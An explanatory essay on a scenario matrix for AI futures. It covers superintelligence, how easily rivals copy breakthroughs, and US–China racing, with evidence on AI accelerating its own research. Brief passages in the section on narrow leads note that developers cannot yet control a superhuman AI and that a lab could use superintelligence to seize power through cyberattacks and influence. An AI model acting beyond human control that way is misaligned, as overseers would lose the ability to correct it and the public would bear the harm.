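# Scenario matrices for AI futures: superintelligence, catching up and rival racing

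## What a scenario matrix is, and the three questions about AI

A scenario matrix is a grid that planners build by combining the possible answers to two or more uncertain questions about the future. Each question has a few possible answers, usually two opposite ones, and each combination describes one possible future. Planners can test a decision against these futures before making it. Businesses have used such grids since the late 1960s.

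In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published in Foreign Affairs on 27 January 2026, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman use a scenario matrix that combines three yes-or-no questions about AI to produce eight possible worlds. The first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself repeatedly. The second is whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy to copy. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time.

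### Forecasts and scenarios

A scenario is a possible future to plan against, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. A planner can use a scenario without believing that it will come true, much as an engineer tests a bridge design against a flood that may never arrive. Schwartz and Ogilvy (1998), in *Plotting Your Scenarios*, compare scenarios to hypotheses about different futures and distinguish them from both predictions and strategies. Other writers use the word more loosely. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found more than two dozen definitions in the literature, and van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, started from the assumption that no single definition is correct.

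The classic case for scenarios comes from Pierre Wack, an economist who directed the business environment division of Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are usually about right, since tomorrow mostly resembles today, and that this makes them dangerous because managers come to rely on them and the forecasts then fail when conditions change. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. Wack doubted that better forecasters would solve this problem, and he wanted planners to make uncertainty part of their reasoning.

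Wack thought some developments were predictable, though, and called them predetermined elements. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, floods will reach the towns downstream within days. Predetermined elements belong in every scenario of a set, while the scenarios differ in how they answer the open questions. Deciding which questions are open is itself a judgment about the future, so a matrix always involves some forecasting.

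### Axes, poles and worlds

An axis is one uncertain question in the matrix, and its poles are the two opposite answers. A world is one cell of the matrix, with one answer from each axis.

Each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds, because every existing world splits into a yes version and a no version. *n* such questions give 2ⁿ worlds, so two questions give four, three give eight and ten give 1,024. When questions have more than two answers, multiplying the number of answers to each question gives the number of worlds. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives the example of an object with five possible colours, five textures and three sizes, which makes 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 combinations.

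Many scenario sets are not matrices. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's four scenarios for AI in 2030, which differ only in whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A matrix combines two or more questions, so planners can also ask whether a policy that suits accelerating progress still works when rivals can copy every advance.

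*Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, a practitioner's guide, warns that labeling the two poles of an axis with a plain yes and no tends to produce a good future, a bad future and more of the same. It advises making the poles different in kind and describing each with several features. Sullivan and Feldman's first axis does this fairly well. Its poles are superintelligence and "bounded and jagged" AI, whose progress meets limits, at least for a while, and whose abilities are uneven across tasks. The pole "China is not racing" is only a negative, so they have to add a description of what Beijing would do with its money and effort instead.

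### From Shell to the grid

Wack drew his first two-by-two matrix in 1968, while he worked for Shell's French company. He knew that Herman Kahn had used scenarios at the RAND Corporation to think about nuclear war, and he wanted to try the technique on a business. One axis was whether the supply of natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil in France, would be large or small. The other was whether the government would liberalise the French oil regime, which favoured national companies, or leave it alone.

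Wack concluded that combining obvious uncertainties did little to help people make decisions, and that the four cells led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". He later called such sets first-generation scenarios, useful for understanding a situation and finding better questions. His later scenarios relied more on studying what each player in the oil market wanted and could do. For instance, he noticed that no exporting country had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the income, so none had a strong motive to pump as much as the standard forecasts required. In September 1972 he presented Shell's top management with a family of scenarios built around a disruption of oil supply. He placed the disruption in 1975, but it happened in the autumn of 1973.

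*A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of Wack, credits him and his colleague Ted Newland with Shell's scenario planning. Wack's successor at Shell, Peter Schwartz, brought the grid to a wider public. He co-founded a consultancy, the Global Business Network, and in 1991 published a best-seller, *The Art of the Long View*. In the network's version, a group picks two uncertainties, crosses them, writes a story for each of the four combinations and then discusses what the stories imply for the decision at hand. Bishop and colleagues call the technique excellent, but they regret that it is so dominant that most practitioners do not know of the others.

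One of those others, morphological analysis, is older and more general. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed it from the 1940s. The analyst lists any number of questions, lists any number of possible answers under each, and forms a combination by picking one answer from every list. The two-by-two grid is the smallest useful case.

The difficulty is that the number of combinations grows quickly as questions are added. Ritchey describes a Swedish study of the country's bomb shelters in which a reduced matrix with six questions had 2,304 combinations, and the full matrix with ten had more than 500,000. Analysts reduce the number by checking pairs of answers for contradictions. In the shelter study, giving everyone the same quality of shelter contradicts any policy of favouring certain regions, so analysts can discard every combination that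 contains both. Ritchey says a few hundred such checks can cover 100,000 combinations.

Sullivan and Feldman's matrix lies between the two traditions. It has three axes, one more than the business grid and the most that anyone can draw as a solid box. Its eight worlds are few enough to describe one by one.

### Sullivan and Feldman's argument

Sullivan was President Joe Biden's National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025 and now teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School. Feldman is a law student at Yale who previously built AI systems in the US government. Sullivan and Feldman write that every confident argument about AI policy "rests on hidden assumptions" about which story of AI is true. People who want the government to put frontier research first assume that breakthroughs will build on one another and that rivals will struggle to reproduce them. People who would rather spread American systems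 abroad often assume the opposite. Two officials can therefore argue about spending when they really disagree about how fast China can copy a model.

Their remedy is to state the assumptions as answers to the three questions. The order in which they go through the combinations gives the worlds their numbers:

| World | AI progress | Catching up with a breakthrough | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing |
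| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing |
| Five | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing |
| Six | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing |
| Seven | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing |
| Eight | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing |

Superintelligence arrives in Worlds One to Four but not in Worlds Five to Eight. Within each group of four, catching up is hard in the first two worlds and easy in the last two. China races in the odd-numbered worlds. World One is therefore the most extreme contest, which Sullivan and Feldman place somewhere between an arms race and a space race. In World Eight, AI resembles many earlier technologies.

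Sullivan and Feldman say the matrix's purpose is "to discipline strategy in the face of uncertainty", and that they are not trying to forecast which world will come. But they also want officials to choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and to revise the odds of each world as evidence comes in. Those odds are forecasts. The matrix changes how officials use them, because officials must also judge a policy by its results in the less likely worlds.

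Other users of AI grids mix the two activities more openly. For the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), Jessica Brandt, Adam Segal and colleagues crossed two questions about 2035: how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI will be, and how coherent the rules governing it will be. They then asked more than 350 experts to score both from zero to one hundred, and more than 80 percent scored the coherence of governance below fifty. On concentration the experts split into two camps, and only 10 percent chose a score near the middle. A question that divides informed people makes a good axis, because planners who settled on one answer would be disagreeing with half of the experts. Coherent governance is closer to a minority view that planners keep in the grid in case it proves right.

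Wack's complaint could be made against Sullivan and Feldman's grid too. Anybody who follows the debate already knows its three uncertainties, and the bare table above would not help a minister decide anything. The grid's value depends on two things Sullivan and Feldman add to it, a set of policies for each world and the demand that people who propose a policy say which worlds they have in mind.

### The technical terms

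Compute, or computing power, covers the chips, software and data centres that developers need to build and run AI systems. Developers use it for training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model applies what it has learned to produce answers. Because inference needs compute, a country with a perfect copy of a model but few chips could not offer it to many users.

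Training produces a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million in early 2026. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying that cost.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release such models, stresses that other people can then reuse, modify and adapt them. Many open-weight models do not qualify as "open source", a stricter label that normally requires the developer to also release components such as the source code and training data.

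In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate them. This requires no access to the teacher's weights, and the teacher's owner may notice only that one customer is using the model unusually heavily.

Export controls are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. In this debate, the term mostly refers to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. These controls restrict China's access to compute, but less than the rules suggest, because buyers can smuggle chips or rent time on chips in another country. At a Harvard forum in October 2026, Jake Sullivan said that China produces only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap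 in AI Development*, 2026).

Van Notten and colleagues distinguish scenarios about conditions that an organisation cannot directly influence, such as the gas supply in Wack's French grid, from scenarios about matters that it can. The difficulty of catching up fits oddly in the matrix because it is partly of the second kind. Washington can raise or lower it by tightening or loosening export controls, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge.

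### Catch-up and diffusion

Catch-up and diffusion are easy to confuse. Catch-up happens when a rival reproduces a capability that the leader already has, and its natural measure is time. Sullivan was talking about catch-up when he told the Harvard audience that the American lead over China was about six months. Diffusion is the spread and everyday use of AI systems, at home and abroad, and is measured by counting users. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half of the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

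A country can do well at one and badly at the other. Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on American technological competitiveness, told the same Harvard forum that China takes a technology, builds it at home, scales it up and sells it cheaply around the world, as it did with 5G networks, drones and solar panels. A company following that plan can stay months behind the frontier and still win most customers. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations said in the podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026) that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

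The two processes are easy to confuse, partly because publishing a model's weights helps both. It gives rivals a copy to study and users everywhere a free product. Writers also use the words differently. The Council on Foreign Relations survey used "diffusion" for the spread of the ability to build frontier models, which is catch-up by many countries at once. Sullivan and Feldman mostly keep the two apart, but they describe chip controls as a way of "slowing diffusion" in their account of World Three, where they evidently mean slowing a rival's progress.

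In their matrix, catch-up is an axis, while diffusion is something governments pursue. The answers to the three questions determine how much effort diffusion deserves. When rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, most of the remaining advantage lies in getting one's own systems into use first. When copying takes years, a government can be more selective about who receives them.

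## First axis: superintelligence, or bounded and uneven progress

Sullivan and Feldman's first axis runs from superintelligence to bounded and jagged AI. A superintelligence far exceeds human ability and improves itself recursively, using each gain in capability to make further gains. Bounded and jagged AI still has impressive scientific, economic and military uses but brings no "singular break with history". It may excel at mathematics or coding yet struggle with judgment, creativity or some physical tasks.

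The answer matters mainly for spending. If superintelligence is coming, they write, even a narrow lead could be decisive, which would justify massive investment at the frontier. If it is not, unlimited spending on ambitious research is harder to defend than getting AI into wide use.

### Four claims in one question

The poles differ in four ways: how capable AI becomes, how fast it gets there, how many kinds of work it covers, and whether it speeds up its own development. A person can accept the superintelligence view on one of these and reject it on the others. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the dispute over how fast capabilities will grow from the dispute over whether current approaches can reach high capability at all. It adds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and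 with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones that separate AI's ability to speed up its own development from the breadth of its abilities. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI must beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, so a company could reach the first milestone while its AI was still bad at legal work or sales.

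Even people who expect superintelligence differ on how fast AI will reach it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the same transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

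### Cases that fit neither pole

An AI could be far better than any expert at mathematics and programming but poor at most other work. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls a model jagged when it reaches expert level on many hard tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives the example of an AI shopkeeper that sold metal objects to Anthropic's employees at a loss because it had not looked up what the objects cost.

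Under Sullivan and Feldman's definitions, the brilliant mathematician would count as bounded and jagged. But AI research consists largely of mathematics and code, so this AI might keep improving its successors until the weak spots disappeared. Its place in the matrix depends on whether AI research needs the skills it lacks. Being unable to run a shop would hardly slow its progress, but if it cannot tell a promising experiment from a pointless one, human researchers will still limit the pace.

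Superintelligence could also arrive slowly. If progress from today's systems to superintelligence takes twenty years at a steady pace, a six-month lead is one-fortieth of the total, which a rival can tolerate. If the same progress takes one year, a six-month lead is half of it. Both cases belong to Worlds One to Four, but a narrow lead looks decisive only in the fast one.

A plateau that later ends is harder to place on this axis. Bounded progress means hitting limits "at least for a while", so officials could correctly plan for World Five in 2030 and be in World One in 2034. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, thinks that progress will require new types of models and new breakthroughs, and that unexpected bottlenecks could slow it, so a stop-start path is quite possible.

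The missing date also means that only the arrival of superintelligence could settle the question, since a plateau of any length might still end. "Will AI reach superintelligence by 2035?" would be a better axis. Sullivan and Feldman let planners treat each axis as a spectrum and think in probabilities along it, but planners would still need a date to estimate those probabilities.

| Case | How capable | How fast | How broad | Speeds up its own development |
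|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Far above humans | Accelerating | Broad | Yes |
| Bounded and jagged AI | Limited, at least for a while | Levels off | Uneven | Not enough to escape the limits |
| Brilliant mathematician and coder | Far above humans in places | Fast in places | Narrow | Depends on its weak spots |
| Slow superintelligence | Far above humans | Slow | Broad | Weakly |
| Plateau, then breakthrough | Limited, then far above humans | Stops, then accelerates | Uneven, then broad | Only after the breakthrough |

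### Whether a narrow lead would be decisive

Sullivan and Feldman give the claim about narrow leads only one sentence. It deserves more, because it turns a technical forecast into a reason for emergency spending. The claim assumes that the lead lasts long enough to use, that the leader can turn the lead into power, and that the leader controls the system it has built.

A lead could last because AI does the research. The leader's AI produces a better system sooner, that system speeds up work on the next one, and a rival with weaker AI falls further behind. Segal describes a version of this in which self-improving systems and the enormous cost of computing power widen the gap until middle powers can never close it. But a rival could steal the AI that is widening the lead. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably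 steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

Sullivan and Feldman partly answer this by arguing that arriving first matters even more when progress compounds, because the early mover starts compounding sooner. A stolen model also goes out of date faster when the leader is moving faster, and the thief needs chips to run it. This argument holds up well against a single theft, but less well against a rival that steals every few months, or that knows how to build such a model and has the compute to do it. So superintelligence alone does not make a lead last. It also matters how hard the leader's work is to copy, which is the subject of the second axis. Sullivan and Feldman treat a lead that nobody can overcome as the limiting case of "hard to catch up" on that axis.

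Even if the lead lasts, the leader still has to turn it into economic or military strength. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2023) describes the industrial precedent, in which coal, steel and oil became critical to military success and, at the height of the Second World War, Allied factories produced over 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers. Such conversion takes time, because countries had to retool their factories first.

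Governments may be slow to do the equivalent with AI. In 2025 Sullivan told Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that America led at the frontier but was behind in applying AI to national security, partly for cultural and bureaucratic reasons. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates are now outdated, and changing only the wording of a question can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years. Even so, the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers expected a great deal of work to remain after the capability arrived.

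The capability also belongs to companies. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025. A company's lead becomes a national lead only if the company and the government cooperate.

However, superintelligence might plan its own adoption, and some of its uses need no factories. Segal lists cyberattacks, political influence and new weapons among the ways a lab with superintelligence could seize power. Even a brief lead might be enough if the leader used it to block everyone else, an option Sullivan and Feldman raise for World Four. Conversion could therefore be quick when it needs only software, but slow when it requires manufacturing or soldiers.

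The control premise is the weakest. A country that cannot control its superintelligence has no useful lead, and Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make its aims match their own. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and that this requires more technical work. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Sullivan and Feldman would themselves consider an axis for whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous if the technology came within reach.

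A leader could use part of its lead to work on safety, and Sullivan and Feldman suggest such restraint for World Two, where no rival is close. But a six-month pause would use up a six-month lead. A narrower lead leaves less time for work on control, which is a problem for an argument about narrow leads.

All three premises have to hold. If, for illustration, a planner gave each a 70 percent chance, assuming the others held, the chance of all three would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. One chance in three would still be a serious reason to invest, but it would not support the stronger belief that whoever is ahead when superintelligence arrives has won. Sullivan does not seem to hold that belief, since he told Labenz he expected no end state in which one side simply wins.

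### Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

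The public measurement behind the estimate is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

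Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the doubling is real, individual researchers must have sped up by far more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability growth as the sum of contributions from training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, the contribution from algorithms must rise from one unit to three. If compute used to contribute only half as much as algorithms, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast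 as before. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Algorithmic progress in turn needs researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to around ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

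The result depends heavily on the assumption that extra labour can make up for scarce compute. A discussion of Thomas Kwa's post on how much research gains from faster coding considers a much stricter bottleneck. If half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and none of that work can be sped up or skipped, then even instant coding can only double output. Coding ten times faster would multiply output by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Both models are simplified, and the actual effect depends on how much of the remaining work AI can also take over.

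Anthropic has published a graph of how the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation has changed over time. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend and project a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that a recent trend will hold. Sarma and colleagues say planners should rethink longer timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

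OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research, also supports this conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

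METR's findings changed some forecasts abruptly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely moved. By November, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had already made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even its most aggressive model-based forecast had given that result less than a 4 percent chance. All the forecasters in the November update expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

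Their simpler extrapolations predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods start from data about the same company.

### Evidence that AI is still uneven

OpenAI's average combines very different success rates. Its agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The company said that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

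Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. On 20 November 2026, METR published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which reports both results, gives a likely reason. Developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, but this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The same difficulty applies to choosing a research direction.

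Benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, a model that appears from benchmarks to handle a 33-hour task could reliably handle one hour of ordinary research work.

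### Which pole the evidence favours

Sullivan and Feldman put "bounded" and "jagged" at the same end of the axis, but uneven abilities are weak evidence of a limit on progress. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, so AI's present weaknesses are a poor guide to what it will be unable to do a year later. Current AI is plainly jagged, and a planner who looked only at its weaknesses would place the world among Worlds Five to Eight. But the same AI is helping its developers build better systems faster, which is the process that could lead to Worlds One to Four.

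On balance, the evidence favours the superintelligence pole more than it did when Sullivan and Feldman published their essay in January 2026. The best-supported of the four claims is that AI speeds up its own development. That support comes mainly from one company and from tasks with clear answers. It does not show that the acceleration will compound, as it would have to for a doubled pace of development to lead to superintelligence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

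Research judgment is the bottleneck to watch. In June 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On one open-ended task, METR (2026) saw the model choose poorly which metrics to pursue and which information to prioritize. If this judgment improves along with coding, today's jagged AI could be an early stage of superintelligence. If it lags for years, faster coding will run into the limit that Kwa's readers describe, and progress could level off at a high but bounded point.

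Sullivan's own planning assumption was less definite than either end of the axis. In 2025 he told Labenz that governments must make decisions on the basis that transformative AI within a couple of years was "a distinct possibility", but he would not call it certain even by 2030. He had sent *AI 2027* to many people and asked technologists how accurate it was, and their answers differed. He also admitted that he struggled with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement, which a few months later became half of his definition of superintelligence. His assumption was reasonable in 2025. By December 2026, planners should treat superintelligence as a leading candidate for the base case, while keeping a plan for AI that is excellent at writing research code but mediocre at deciding what to research.

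## Second axis: how hard it is for a rival to catch up

How long a lead lasts depends on how quickly a rival can reproduce the work behind it. Sullivan and Feldman call this the fast-follow problem. At the easy end of their second axis, rivals copy breakthroughs quickly by stealing them, imitating the finished model or finding ways to train on older hardware. At the hard end, frontier capability depends on hardware, data, expertise and talent that a rival cannot copy along with the model.

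Sullivan and Feldman do not say how long a delay has to be before catching up counts as hard. No single number would work, since a six-month lag matters far more when AI is improving quickly. The label "easy" also covers both a China with good spies and a China with good chip factories, and a policy that counters one may do nothing about the other.

### Six ways to catch up

Spies can steal a finished model's weights or the methods its developer used to train it. Stolen methods stay useful for longer because the thief can build on them, but the thief must pay for a training run to use them. The main defence is security around the developer's data centres and staff. Export law adds little because it relies on licensing, which spies ignore. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department scrapped the export-control category it had created for model weights in January 2025, according to the law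 firm Morrison Foerster's guide to that month's new chip rules, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A rival needs no spies if the developer publishes the weights. A developer can avoid this by keeping them private, but it cannot reverse a decision to publish, because nobody can recall a file that many people have downloaded. China currently gains little this way, because its own open-weight models are better than America's. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on a general index of AI capability, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

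Distillation lets a company with few chips benefit from computing that a richer company has already paid for. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that distillation may cut the compute needed several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. Distillation also takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (words and word fragments) are enough to distill the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

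Distillation does not transfer everything, though. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 percent on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A student model about one twenty-fifth its size scored 83.9 percent on MATH but only 33.8 percent on GPQA, less than half of R1's score. A benchmark in a subject that distills well can therefore make a copy look more complete than it is. Epoch AI adds that strong reasoning also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to do for itself.

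Developers can obstruct distillation by closing suspicious accounts or by reserving their best models for selected customers. In 2026 the Trump administration went further and restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. It is hard to tell how well such measures work. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot faced allegations in July 2026 of improperly extracting capabilities from American models while developing Kimi K3. If the allegations are true, the safeguards at the time did not reliably prevent distillation. The safeguards may have improved by November, when Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had not released its flagship GLM-5.5 as planned. A single anonymous source attributed part of the delay to better defences against distillation, according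 to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Algorithms and know-how spread when researchers talk, change jobs or work out a method from public clues. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several competitors followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months of its release, some using several times less training compute. Salaries that keep researchers from leaving slow this spread, and so does secrecy. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for that purpose.

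Epoch AI doubts that a rival can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute by copying the leader's methods. Leaders also learn from followers. And even a company that understood a new method on the day it appeared would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

Scarcity can also push a company to use its existing chips more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Export rules can't stop a company from inventing a better algorithm. The leader's best response is to adopt the algorithm and run it on far more chips. Adopting it is easy if the follower has published it.

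Finally, China could make enough advanced chips of its own. To prevent this, the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The November 2026 rules also make it harder for chip factories to produce advanced chips for designers that Washington has not approved. China is still far from making enough. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap in AI capability was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, partly because expanding chip production quickly is difficult, but was less sure about the longer run.

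### What a copied model leaves out

The first argument for "hard" is that a company needs compute for much more than final training runs. Experiments take up most of the compute spending at AI companies, and serving customers requires additional compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Those two companies still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs.

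The leaders also have an advantage in talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Data can be exclusive too. A company with many customers learns from how they use its products, and a rival that copies its model weights does not get those records.

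Suppose that distillation and copied methods together cut a follower's compute needs to a quarter. A tenfold compute disadvantage then shrinks to 2.5-fold, which still leaves the follower behind. The disadvantage could grow again as AI takes over more of the research.

Chinese companies have nevertheless stayed closer than this argument suggests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the model appeared in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Hardware may still matter, since Moonshot uses computing power overseas and the July allegations included the use of export-controlled Nvidia hardware for Kimi K3. Moonshot's success may owe as much to gaps in the export controls as to clever copying.

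### Lag, gap and scale

A follower's distance from the leader can mean a lag in time, a gap in capability or a difference in how much AI each side can run. These measures do not always change together.

We can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to convert a follower's lag in months into a gap in capability. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a follower three months behind is 14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points behind. If progress doubles to 28 points a year and the follower stays three months behind, the gap doubles to 7 points. To hold the gap at 3.5 points, the follower would have to cut its lag to about six weeks.

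Something like this may have happened in 2026. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Eight points in four months is 24 points a year, well above 14.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the lag can also be measured in two directions. The backward lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's present score, and the forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present score. A follower that is 3.5 points behind and improves by only 7 points a year will need six months, even if the leader passed the follower's level just three months ago.

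Neither the lag nor the gap measures scale. A rival that stole the leader's best model would reduce both to zero. But if it had only a tenth as many chips as the leader, it could run only about a tenth as many AI analysts, programmers or researchers. In Cotra's model of AI research, a tenth of the labour and a tenth of the compute for experiments produce a tenth of the progress, so the leader would soon pull ahead again.

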